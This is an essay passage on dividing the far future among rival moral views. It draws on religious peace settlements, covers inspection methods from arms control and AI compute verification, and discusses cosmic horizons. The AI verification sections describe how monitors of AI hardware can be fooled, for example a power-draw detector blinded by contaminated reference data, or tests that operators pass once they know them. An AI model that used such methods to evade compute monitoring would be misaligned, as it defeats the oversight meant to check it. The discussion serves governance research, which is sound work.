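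Applying the rule was much harder. "The state of things in 1624" could mean what the ruler had wanted, what each church had owned, or what ordinary people had practised. Sweden argued for the last but rarely got its way. In 1651 the two sides listed 119 disputed cases and considered only 31 of them resolved, and Protestants were still asking for a commission on such cases in 1709. Only a minority of places followed the rule to the letter. In Osnabrück the parishes stayed as they were in 1650. Even so, Duhamelle accepts Fuchs's argument that the rule served as a pledge of trust and an obligation to reach agreement, and says that its authority grew during the eighteenth century.

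The treaty also improved the position of religious minorities. In the translation published by German History in Documents and Images, subjects who had no right of worship in 1624 could pray at home, attend services in the neighbourhood, and send their children to schools of their own faith abroad. Nobody could exclude them from guilds, hospitals or churchyards because of their religion. Another article provides for people whose lord orders them to emigrate, so the accompanying summary goes too far in stating that rulers lost the right to make subjects choose between conforming and leaving. In 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg began expelling more than 20,000 Protestants. Protestant states protested, and the king in Prussia resettled most of those expelled, but no religious war followed.

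### What kept the peace

Historians disagree about how much treaties mattered compared with local habits. In *Divided by Faith* (2007), Benjamin Kaplan argues that toleration began as a set of practices in mixed communities, before philosophers made it a principle. Ptaszynski lists several of the practices Kaplan describes: people walked to services in the next territory, two faiths took turns in one church, and Dutch Catholics worshipped in private houses that looked like any others from the street. History News Network's *Benjamin J. Kaplan* contrasts this account with that of Perez Zagorin, who wrote a history of the *idea* of toleration.

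A reviewer quoted in First Things' *Protestants and Catholics* concludes from Kaplan's book that there was more religious freedom in the sixteenth century than after the religious wars. If so, Westphalia may deserve less credit for liberty than for peace. Its articles on home worship and services across the border also look like older local customs written into law. For dividing the future among moral views, this suggests that the borders between shares may matter less than what people can do across them.

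The four cases give some support to using guarantees that don't depend on one party. The king could revoke the Edict of Nantes because he was its only guarantor. At Westphalia, every party promised to defend the terms against anyone who broke them, whatever the offender's religion. If three years of peaceful remedies failed, they all had to help the injured side. Sweden and France had signed too, so a prince who ignored the treaty risked facing foreign armies. In the Empire's assembly, the Catholic and Protestant members couldn't outvote each other on religious matters, so they had to reach an agreement. The evidence is limited because the four cases differed in many ways, and Poland-Lithuania's failure had at least as much to do with conversions as with enforcement.

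A reference date could help a division too. Suppose the four views in the hundred-galaxy example agreed that the nature-lover could keep its 25 wild galaxies but nobody could create more. The suffering-minimiser would stay at −25 but would no longer risk −26, and the hedonist couldn't extort anything by threatening to make wild nature. But the date would disadvantage newcomers. The Westphalian treaty recognised three faiths and banned all others from the Empire, and a date chosen early in the settlement of space could likewise shut out ways of life that nobody had yet thought of.

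### The campaign against polygamy

A settlement is less likely when one side can win easily. The Mormons, whom mobs had driven out of Missouri and Illinois, moved in 1847 to the Great Salt Lake valley, which then belonged to Mexico. The United States acquired the region a year later, and in 1852 the Church publicly endorsed the polygamy its leaders had practised in private.

Utah was a territory, not a state, so Congress could make laws for it directly. It banned polygamy there in 1862, but few people obeyed. In 1879 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected religious belief but did not excuse a practice that the law forbade. In 1882 Congress made it a crime to live with more than one wife and took away polygamists' right to vote. In 1887 it dissolved the Church as a legal corporation and confiscated most of its property. The Supreme Court upheld that law in May 1890, and the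 Church's president announced the end of new plural marriages that September. Utah became a state in 1896 with a constitution that prohibited polygamy.

The Mormons got no settlement like Augsburg, because they were a small minority with no allied power to guarantee their rights. Their chosen isolation protected them only until the majority's territory reached theirs. The majority imposed one common rule, a ban on polygamy, but did not demand that they give up their religion. The Church survived by accepting the ban. Forethought notes that most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, although small breakaway groups still practise it.

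Whether the campaign was wrong depends on whether polygamy had victims. Its opponents said that it degraded women. But women in Utah had been able to vote since 1870, and many Mormon women defended plural marriage in public. The law of 1887 took the vote away from all women in the territory. If the government wanted to protect women who had no say, it might have begun by consulting the Mormon women who were already speaking publicly about plural marriage.

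### Putting up with what you condemn

The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in his 1996 essay *Toleration: An Impossible Virtue?* that toleration is needed only where it is hard. To tolerate a practice, people must think it deeply wrong and also think it would be wrong to stop it. Much of what looks like toleration is something else, such as indifference, doubt about one's own faith, or a belief that interfering isn't worth the trouble. A Mormon today who no longer cares how anyone else marries, for example, isn't tolerating polygamy. These attitudes can all keep the peace, but people can hold them without valuing anything in the arrangement itself.

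Rainer Forst, in *Toleration in Conflict* (2013), divides the attitude into three parts. A tolerant person has reasons to object to a practice, further reasons to accept it that outweigh the objection without removing it, and a limit beyond which they would reject it. He also distinguishes several kinds of toleration by the relationship between the parties:

- Under *permission*, an authority lets a minority live as it wishes as long as the minority accepts its inferior position. The Edict of Nantes is his example.
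- Under *coexistence*, groups of similar strength put up with each other because they prefer peace to conflict.
- Under *respect*, people who disagree about how to live regard each other as equals, and accept that nobody may impose rules on others without reasons that those others couldn't reasonably reject.
- Under *esteem*, they also see something valuable in each other's way of life.

The suffering-minimiser objects fully to the nature-lover's galaxies. It might still accept them to keep the peace, or because it respects the nature-lover as an equal who sees the matter differently. But respect is harder to apply here, because the suffering-minimiser would be imposing rules for the animals' sake, not for the nature-lover's own good, and it may think that the animals are owed reasons too. If so, their pain falls beyond the limit of toleration, and Forst's account gives the suffering-minimiser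 no reason to tolerate the galaxies. The traditionalist's case is easier because the only people in the hedonist's galaxies are blissful. The traditionalist can condemn copied minds while accepting that the hedonist has as much right to its share as anyone.

### Truce or principle

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls used sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants to illustrate a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worth keeping. Both faiths held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either would have dropped toleration if it had become strong enough. He contrasted this with an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different outlooks support the same political principles, each for moral reasons found within their own outlook. His test for an overlapping consensus is whether a group would keep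 supporting the principles if it became dominant.

By that test, Augsburg was a truce. Its articles were to last until the two churches reunited, and if that never happened they were to stay in force only because there was nothing better. France failed the test openly in 1685. Westphalia fits the theory less well. Its text also provided for eventual religious agreement, and neither side gave up its claim to the truth, yet it governed relations between the faiths for a century and a half. Duhamelle argues that this was because the peace came to rest on law and long possession, so nobody had to decide who was right. Rawls allowed for something similar, since he thought people who first obey a truce out of caution may come to value its terms. But the balance between the Empire's two religious parties also lasted, so Westphalia can't show whether the terms would have survived without it.

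A division of the future would need to survive bigger changes in power than religious settlements did. If the holders of one view learned how to seize other shares safely, a truce would give them no reason to hold back. An overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the division for its own moral reasons, would. Several groups could probably find such reasons. Many people of traditional faith believe that sincere belief can't be forced, and total utilitarians may want a rule against conquest because conquest destroys so much value. It is harder to find a reason for someone who counts only suffering and gains nothing from having a share.

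### Limits of the comparison

War helped bring the parties to settle at Augsburg and Westphalia, but it might not push every moral view to settle. Suppose two views in the hundred-galaxy example fight over their combined 50 galaxies, the war destroys some of them, and the winner takes the rest. Each view will start the war if it expects a higher score from fighting than from the truce. The table shows how likely each view must think victory is before it will start the war.

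| Galaxies destroyed by the war | Hedonist, fighting the traditionalist | Traditionalist, fighting the hedonist | Suffering-minimiser, fighting the nature-lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A fifth | 62.5% | 55.4% | 37.5% |
| Half | Never worth fighting | 71.4% | Any chance at all |

With a fifth destroyed, for example, the suffering-minimiser scores 0 if it wins and −40 if it loses, compared with −25 under the truce. A more destructive war deters the hedonist, who wants the galaxies. It deters the traditionalist less, and it encourages the suffering-minimiser, who only wants wild nature gone and finds an empty galaxy as good as any other. The figures leave out the suffering caused by the war itself, which could easily reverse the last column, and suffering-focused writers such as Vinding reject violence. But exhaustion can't bring about a settlement as it did in 1648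 if one of the parties has nothing it fears losing.

Trade also gave neighbours a reason to get along. The Augsburg articles forbade rulers to cut off each other's food or interfere with each other's trade, and the Westphalian treaties reopened commerce on the Rhine. Cities with two faiths had to share markets and wells. Groups that hold different shares of the future may be too far apart to need each other, although distance could also make interference harder.

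Another difference is what people feared. Episcopal Café's *A revisionist history of tolerance*, which quotes a column on Kaplan's book, explains that a century before Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1781 that a neighbour's beliefs neither picked his pocket nor broke his leg, most Europeans thought that indulging heresy endangered both their pockets and their souls. God might punish a whole town for its heretics, and heretics might lead its children astray. A ruler could remove much of this danger by keeping his own territory pure, so borders helped. Borders do nothing for people who object to suffering wherever it occurs, so in this respect the religious settlements faced an easier problem than a division of the future would.

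People who objected to heresy also cared about souls abroad, which is why the Peace of Augsburg needed a rule against converting a neighbour's subjects. But those subjects could petition rulers, worship in hidden chapels, or emigrate. Even the Protestants expelled from Salzburg could find a king who wanted them. The animals in the nature-lover's galaxies can do none of this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

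Slavery may be a closer precedent for such cases. Forethought notes that in the nineteenth century many countries abolished slave trading and slave ownership under pressure from Britain. Few people today think Britain should have respected the slaveholders' way of life in return for peace. The parallel with animals is imperfect because some slaves resisted and testified, but the people who made treaties about the trade did not ask for the slaves' consent. If historians judge a toleration settlement by how well its signatories got on with each other, it can look like a success for centuries.

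## Can conduct inside a share be checked without ending its privacy?

When a settlement bans a practice or compensates a view for giving it up, somebody has to check whether the view has stopped. In the trade where the nature-lover makes all its galaxies suffering-free in return for extra ones, it could gain by secretly leaving them all wild. If it values a suffering-free galaxy at 0.9, it ends up with 27.8 galaxies, which are worth 25 to it if it keeps its promise and 27.8 if it cheats. If it values a suffering-free galaxy at only 0.5, it receives 25 extra galaxies, for a total of 50, and cheating doubles its score from 25 to 50.

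Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to check AI agreements between rival states and borrows a deterrence rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Under this rule, someone who wants to cheat unnoticed will hold back if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is greater than the gain. If the nature-lover would lose every galaxy when caught, inspectors would need a better than 10% chance of catching it if it values suffering-free nature at 0.9, and better than 50% if it values it at 0.5. With milder penalties, they would need to catch it more often.

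### Why suffering is hard to detect

Forests change the light that a planet reflects, so a distant observer might be able to tell a galaxy of wild nature from an empty one. It is harder to establish whether the animals in those forests feel pain, but inspectors could examine some of them. Animals on Earth share ancestors with humans, so biologists can check them for the kinds of nerves and brain structures that carry pain in people.

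Inspectors couldn't tell from the outside whether a digital mind is suffering. A computer running a mind in agony might use the same chips and draw the same power as one running a contented mind or a weather forecast. Its output could mislead them too, since a program may print "I am in pain" and feel nothing, or suffer but be designed never to complain. Reading the code wouldn't be enough, because inspectors would still need to know which systems can suffer and what makes a state painful. Some philosophers think that only living bodies can feel anything. Others think that any system can if it carries out the right computation, but they disagree about which computations those are. The holders of rival moral views would have to agree on answers to these questions, at least for practical purposes, before an inspector could report a violation.

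### Open or closed?

The strongest reason to open the shares to inspection is that animals and digital minds may have no other way to make their suffering known. Inspection also helps groups that keep their promises, because they can't prove it otherwise, and other groups that can't rule out a violation may assume the worst.

Inspectors who can find a torture chamber can also find a share's defences, its inventions and whatever its inhabitants most want to protect, which an extortionist could use. Inspectors could also plant equipment or stir up trouble. Whoever runs the inspections would know more about every share than anyone else, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that verification without restraint could concentrate information and power. If the inhabitants are digital, inspecting them could amount to reading their thoughts.

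Inspection can also cause offence that ignorance would have prevented. Whether secrecy helps depends on what an objector cares about. If the traditionalist loses 10 points because copied minds exist, it loses them whether or not its adherents know about the copies. If the loss comes only from its adherents' distress at hearing about the copies, a closed border would raise its score from 15 to 25. The suffering-minimiser gains nothing from a closed border, because the animals suffer just as much behind it.

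*Stratified Utopia* takes the case for closure furthest. Its shells around the Earth need *firewalls* that stop information from travelling from the stranger outer shells to the more familiar inner ones. The paper gives three reasons. People in the inner shells want a recognisable human life, not a science-fiction one. They might find it hard to care about ordinary things if they knew what was happening on a cosmic scale. And minds in distant galaxies could change the inner shells' values by offering trades, making arguments or announcing that they exist.

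The author considers this unjust because, by most standards of welfare, people in the inner shells live worse lives than people further out and don't know that they could have something better. The author proposes moving them outwards when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection. Anyone who believes that death should be final would stay dead. Alternatively, a person could split into two copies while alive, one of which leaves.

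Firewalls would make a common floor difficult to enforce. The traditionalist would probably live in an inner shell and the hedonist further out, so the people who object couldn't look. Someone outside the wall would have to check for them, and they could never find out whether that guardian was honest. The remedy at death would also be intrusive, since whoever ran it would need to know what each dying person would want after long reflection. A wall that kept children ignorant of other ways of life would also undermine the lessons meant to protect their freedom to leave.

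### Limiting what inspectors learn

Inspectors can answer a particular question without seeing everything. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a compromise called *managed access*. Under its *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a member that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection of a specific site. The team includes nobody from either country, and the host gets at least 12 hours' notice of the location. The inspectors and the host negotiate a perimeter, the inspectors watch the exits, and the host must give them access within 108 hours of their arrival at the point of entry.

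Before the inspectors go in, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment with shrouds and log off its computers. It can limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. If there are many buildings, it can ask the inspectors to inspect only a certain number, which they choose at random. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides has nothing to do with the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable and may not keep irrelevant material.

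These rules suit chemicals because chemicals leave traces in air and soil and because governments have agreed on a list of them. A deleted program leaves no such traces. The host can have five days' notice before it must admit inspectors, and the rules exempt people leaving the site from inspection. That may not matter much for a stockpile of nerve agent, but someone could carry a digital mind out in a pocket. Governments have also accused one another of breaking the treaty without requesting a challenge inspection, and some officials and analysts worried that disuse would make the procedure a weaker deterrent.

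Nuclear warheads are harder to check, because even a measurement can reveal the design. Earlier proposals would have passed the detector's signal through a device that removed the secret parts. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* points out that the inspector could use such a device to siphon off data, and the owner could use it to make harmless objects look like warheads. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a method that avoids the problem by never recording the secret. In cryptography, a *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

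An earlier version, Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number:

1. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
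2. Bob chooses nine of the pairs and checks that the two buckets in each match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets. If the totals are equal, so were the bags.

Suppose each bag holds 30 marbles and the last pair of buckets started with 5,172 each. Bob then counts 5,202 in both buckets and can't tell how many came from the bags. To hide unequal bags, Alice has to rig one pair in advance and hope Bob leaves it for last, which happens one time in ten.

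In the warhead test, neutrons take the place of marbles. The host shows the inspector a reference warhead and a test item, and an array of detectors counts the neutrons that pass through each. The host secretly preloads the detectors so that a genuine warhead brings them all to the same total, which leaves a blank image. If the total is 5,000 and 1,200 neutrons pass through the reference at one spot, the host preloads 3,800 there. A host with a fake could preload a second array to suit it, but the inspector decides at random which array goes with which item. A cheating host therefore escapes detection half the time in one round and about 3% of the time over five. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

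In computer simulations, the earlier version of the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later showed they could compare objects without revealing sensitive information. But the method shows only that two objects match, so the inspector must already know that the reference is a real warhead.

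Inspectors could instead check a warhead for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Glaser and colleagues point out that a host who knows the thresholds also knows which tricks will go unnoticed. A list of signs of pain would have the same weakness, since a designer who knew the list could build a mind that suffered without showing any of them.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) generalises from such cases. It uses "structured transparency" for any system that enforces preset rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can signal that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. Such arrangements are hard to make for three reasons. People can copy information once they have it. Information also comes in bundles, so a driver who wants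 to prove their age has to show the whole licence. And an overseer who sees everything also needs oversight.

The researchers break the solution into five parts. In an inspection of the hedonist's galaxies, these would mean:

- *Input privacy*: a program examines the hedonist's records, and the inspectors can't read them.
- *Output privacy*: nobody can work out more from the answer than it was meant to convey.
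- *Input verification*: the inspectors can confirm that the records are genuine.
- *Output verification*: both sides can confirm that the agreed test ran correctly.
- *Flow governance*: neither side can change the rules alone.

Output privacy requires limiting questions as well as answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one item among a million, so inspectors who could ask anything could eventually learn everything.

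Cryptographers have tools for each part, including methods of computing on encrypted data. Trask and colleagues stress that these tools don't determine which arrangements are good. Someone could use them to hide manipulation as effectively as to protect medical records.

| Method | What inspectors learn | What stays hidden | What the parties must already agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Whether listed chemicals are present | Papers, screens and covered equipment | Which chemicals to look for |
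| Zero-knowledge warhead test | Whether an item matches the reference | The design of both | That the reference is genuine |
| Structured transparency | The answer to an agreed question | Everything else in the records | Which question to ask, and what counts as a yes |

### What inspectors can confirm about AI today

Countries that want to limit AI face a similar problem, because they would have to check what rivals' computers are doing without stealing their secrets. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks: that declared computations ran as claimed, that declared systems have the required properties, that known data centres do nothing undeclared, and that nobody has hidden data centres. They describe six sources of evidence, three of which come from people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Some of these could start with little preparation. The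 other three are security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get around these last three until much more research is done.

Some private checks already work between parties that cooperate. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The parties could inspect the code and then run it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. The demonstration relied on a family of technologies that includes *confidential computing*, in which hardware shields a computation from outsiders. Harack thinks such methods are probably good enough for commercial models but might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or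 China.

He also notes that the inspector may need to keep the test secret, because an operator who knows it can prepare computations that pass it and still defeat its purpose. For the most sensitive cases, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

Other kinds of checks are further off. One would confirm that a particular AI model produced a particular output inside a protected part of a chip. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this check as near-term. Cloud companies have the components but haven't built them into their main AI services. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a finding that detailed verification of workloads is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", though the technology is getting closer.

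A chip's power use gives some evidence of what it is doing, without access to the code. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared activity was running a finished model or sitting idle, and the banned activity was training a model. A detector that had learned only from declared activity caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

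But the detector depended on a reference recording free of training. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every window of one disguised training run and raised no alarm on permitted work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) adds that a power meter can't by itself confirm that the declared computation ran.

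Network traffic reveals more. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the inspector records a hash of all data entering and leaving a data centre, which is a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. The operator can later show that its declared work matches the hashes. The paper doesn't address which work should be allowed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how an operator could also prove that it did no forbidden work, by showing that receipts for permitted work add up to the full capacity of its computers.

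All this assumes that inspectors know where the computers are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden sites is the first check to fail as the sites get smaller. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-class AI chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI located facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities. Nobody knows how much hardware it takes to run a mind that can suffer, but if a single rack of computers is enough, someone could hide one in a great many places in a galaxy.

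### An inspection of the hedonist's share

Suppose the common floor bans running digital minds in severe pain, and the other views want to know whether the hedonist's minds are as blissful as it claims. They could combine these methods as follows:

1. The hedonist declares all its computers and what they run, and inspectors search for undeclared ones.
2. Devices on the cables hash all the traffic at each site and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The hedonist keeps the full records. Power sensors check whether the declared work accounts for the computers' capacity.
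3. The inspectors choose a random sample of the hashes, and the hedonist must produce the matching records.
4. In a sealed room, machines supplied by both sides run the sampled computations again and check that the results agree.
5. A program decides whether any of the computations contained a mind in severe pain.
6. Only a yes or a no leaves the room.

Most of steps 2 to 4 and step 6 come from Cankaya's working draft, which is only a design. The draft also calls for an agreed procedure for anomalies, because a mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. Inspectors could not reach a distant galaxy within 108 hours, so their equipment would have to be there already. Its reports could reach the other shares only while the galaxy stayed within their horizon.

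Random sampling works well even in a very large share. If one computation in a thousand contains a mind in pain, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one, however many computations there are in total. But a clean sample could still miss many victims. In a share with a hundred trillion minds, a rate of just under one in a thousand would mean nearly a hundred billion in pain, and every one would matter to the suffering-minimiser. Rerunning a sampled computation might also make a suffering mind go through its pain again. Inspectors could avoid that by examining a complete record of the first run, but the hedonist would then have to store vastly more data.

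No existing method supplies step 5. In a chemical inspection, the treaty lists what to look for, and in the warhead test, the inspector has a genuine warhead for comparison. Nobody has an agreed list of the features that make a computation painful, or a digital mind that everyone accepts is in pain. Kimpson could check a detector by giving it work known to be training, but checking a pain detector the same way would require creating a mind in pain.

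An imperfect test would also invade the privacy of innocent minds. Suppose the test is right 99% of the time and one computation in a thousand contains a mind in pain. Out of 100,000 computations, the test would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 999. Inspecting the flagged computations would therefore mostly expose minds that were not in pain.

The views could avoid testing every mind by agreeing on a list of approved designs. Inspectors would then only have to check that each mind matched a listed design, and a zero-knowledge method might let them do this without seeing the design. But the views would still have to decide what goes on the list. Someone who thinks computers can't feel anything would approve every design, while someone who thinks even simple programs may suffer would approve almost none. A short list might leave out the minds that the hedonist considers best.

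The views might agree on a test for pain that none of them thinks is correct, much as the negotiators at Westphalia agreed to use 1624 as the reference year for deciding which side would hold a church. Catholics and Protestants could see who currently held a church, even if they argued about who had held it in 1624. But if the agreed test missed a mind in pain, nobody outside that mind might ever know.

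## Does distance in an expanding universe settle the problem?

Space is expanding, and the gaps between distant galaxies will eventually grow too fast for light to cross. The holders of shares on either side of such a gap won't be able to invade, pay or even see one another. Waiting long enough might therefore seem to solve the problem of views that object to each other's shares.

### How far anyone can reach

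Galaxies move apart because the space between them stretches, like marks on a rubber band. In the late 1990s, two teams studying exploding stars found evidence that the expansion is speeding up, as *The Cosmological Parameters (2025)* (2026) recounts. Cosmologists call the unknown cause *dark energy*. In the standard model of cosmology (ΛCDM), the density of dark energy never changes, and distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

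In such a universe, a ray of light can travel forever and still pass only a limited number of galaxies. Suppose distances already doubled every 12 billion years, and we plot the ray's progress on a map of where the galaxies are today. In its first 12 billion years, the ray covers about 8.7 billion light years of the map. By then distances have doubled, so in the next 12 billion years it covers only half as much, about 4.3 billion, then about 2.2 billion, and so on. The total never exceeds 17.3 billion light years.

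This limit is an *event horizon*, a boundary that nothing setting out now can ever cross. *The peculiar case of the Viaggiu holographic dark energy* (2026) gives the general formula for its distance at time t:

R = a(t) × ∫ dt / a(t), from t to the infinite future

where a(t) is the scale of the universe, and distances are in light years if times are in years. Such a horizon exists only if the expansion accelerates.

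The expansion hasn't yet settled into steady doubling, so the present horizon is a little closer. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light years. The sphere inside it is the affectable universe, which contains 20 billion galaxies. The *observable universe*, the region whose light has had time to reach Earth, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. The affectable part is therefore (16.5 / 46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of its volume. Nobody on Earth can ever affect the rest, although astronomers can see it as it was long ago.

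The affectable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in 5 billion of its volume. Waiting a million years before setting out would put only about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, but waiting a billion years would put 20% out of reach, and 10 billion years 80%. After about 150 billion years (other estimates range from 100 to 175 billion), light will be able to travel only within groups of galaxies held together by gravity, not between them. The Milky Way's group has 55 galaxies.

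Most shares would lose touch with Earth much sooner. Settlers who travel at almost the speed of light to a galaxy 10 billion light years away use up 10 billion of the 16.5 billion light years, so a message they send on arrival can cover only 6.5 billion more and will never reach Earth. Ord calculates that a traveller can go at most 8.2 billion light years and still get back, and only about 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies are that close.

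### Is dark energy fading?

All these figures assume that dark energy stays constant. Cosmologists describe it with a number, *w*, which is its pressure divided by its energy density. Ord sets out what different values would mean:

| Value of w | What happens to the expansion | Do distant shares lose contact? |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | It tears apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms | Yes, and then everything ends |
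| −1 (the standard model) | It becomes exponential | Yes |
| Between −1 and −1/3 | It keeps accelerating | Yes |
| Between −1/3 and 0 | It slows down | No, because signals can reach any galaxy eventually |

Evidence that w is changing has grown since Ord wrote. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) reports on the first three years of data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. The data suggest that the expansion is still accelerating, but less and less strongly. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is very convinced. The cosmologist George Efstathiou notes that the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but says he is even more confident that its interpretation is wrong.

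*Supernovae Unite* (2026) combined galaxy maps and the afterglow of the Big Bang with 2,884 likely supernovae of a type that astronomers use to measure distances. By one statistical method, the data favored changing dark energy at 3.3 sigma, a result that chance would produce about once in a thousand tries. Another method, which compares how well each model predicts the data as a whole, showed only a weak preference. *Model-independent Constraints on Dark Energy Density* (2026) reports that the choice of supernova collection now changes the result by only 0.2 sigma, whereas earlier collections gave results from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma. Without supernovae, the preference was 2.9 sigma.

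These analyses usually assume that w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a), where a is the scale of the universe compared with today. With the values from the supernova study, w₀ = −0.861 and w_a = −0.60, w passes −1/3 when distances are about 1.9 times what they are now, and then rises without limit. If this formula held indefinitely, the acceleration would end and the horizon would disappear, so distant shares would never permanently lose contact.

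However, the formula is a convenient way to fit past data and may be a poor guide to the future. *ΛCDM* (2025) calls this behaviour surprising and warns about the formula's shortcomings, and *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) explores models that give a similar past expansion without the odd future. One of the models fitted to the data in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) gives a 93.8% preference for a future change in dark energy that may end with the universe collapsing. If it did collapse, shares that had drifted apart would fall back towards each other.

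Better data are coming from the European space telescope Euclid. *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026) describes a catalogue of around a billion objects, whose first part came out in November 2026. But the cosmology blogger telescoper expects no official cosmology results from it before mid-2027 (*Euclid DR1-Foundation*, 2026). For now, people who divide the future can't rely on the horizon to keep their shares apart.

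### What separation ends

If the standard cosmological model is right, different groups of galaxies would eventually lose contact with each other. This would change a great deal for the moral views held in them, but not how those views value what happens.

| | After contact ends |
|---|---|
| Invasion | No fleet can arrive |
| Migration | Nobody can leave for another group of galaxies |
| Observation | Old light still arrives, but no news |
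| Trade | Nobody can deliver a payment or a service |
| Enforcement | Nobody outside can punish a broken promise |
| Outside concern | The suffering-minimiser still scores −25 and the traditionalist 15 |

The items at the top of the table would end before the others, because spacecraft are slower than light. Ord calculates that craft travelling at 2% of the speed of light could no longer leave the Milky Way's group after about 80 billion years. For the next 70 billion years, civilisations with such craft could watch and message other groups but not visit them. Extortion would still be possible. The hedonist could threaten to create wild nature unless the suffering-minimiser ran its own galaxies as the hedonist wished, and nobody could send a force to stop the hedonist.

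Old light could also mislead observers. As a galaxy crosses the horizon, observers elsewhere see events there slow down and never reach the moment of crossing. Suppose the nature-lover kept its galaxies free of suffering until that moment and then brought back the parasites. Everyone else would keep seeing the galaxies free of suffering, fainter and redder over time, until the light became too faint to see.

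Separation does satisfy a few views. Egalitarians who mind inequality only between people who deal with each other would no longer have an objection, and neither would people whose only complaint was the distress of hearing about their neighbours. But people whose views require information about other shares would be worse off. Someone who wants at least one wild galaxy to exist somewhere could no longer check whether anyone else was keeping one.

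### Keeping promises nobody can enforce

If the nature-lover has accepted extra galaxies in return for ending the suffering in its share, it could turn all its galaxies wild again once contact ends, and no one could take the extra ones back. So before contact ends, the parties have to settle both the terms and how to uphold them. For galaxies beyond the halfway mark, that means before the settlers leave.

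They could send a guardian with each group of settlers, perhaps an AI system with the power to stop banned practices. It would have to work for a very long time, since the smallest stars burn for trillions of years. If it had a 1% chance of failing in each billion years, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 billion years and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a trillion. A guardian that went wrong could also be worse than none, because nobody outside could repair or overrule it.

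Another approach is to draw the borders so that the parties never separate. Gravity will hold together the roughly 1,000 galaxies of the Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster, while the rest of the universe recedes. If followers of each of the four views took 250 of them, they would remain close enough to inspect one another, trade, take in refugees and punish cheats, but also to invade and threaten one another. If each group instead took whole clusters, all this contact would end. A suffering-minimiser would probably prefer mixed clusters, and a hedonist who only wanted to be left alone would prefer separate ones.

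The parties could also try to make sure that the settlers want to keep the terms. Ord writes that a civilisation would need to set its outposts off in a good direction before they became isolated, and warns that their values might later drift into something very different. An agreement that each side supports for its own moral reasons could survive this isolation as long as the descendants still held those reasons, whereas a truce that rests on a balance of power would lose its basis.

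### Dangers that cross borders

Some dangers could destroy other shares even if nobody meant any harm. The most extreme is *vacuum decay*. In some theories of particle physics, empty space is not in its lowest energy state, and if a bubble of lower-energy space ever formed, it would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether this can happen, or whether any technology could cause it. Neighbours would get almost no warning, because light from the bubble would arrive only just ahead of it.

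The horizon limits how much damage a bubble could do. One that formed today could spread at most 16.5 billion light years, the farthest that light leaving now can reach. If settlers arrived in a galaxy 10 billion light years away and set one off, it could spread only 6.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances, and would never reach Earth. A bubble that formed in the era of isolation, 150 billion years from now, couldn't leave its own group of galaxies. Ord makes the same point about disasters in general, and adds that isolation might allow each outpost more freedom in how it runs itself.

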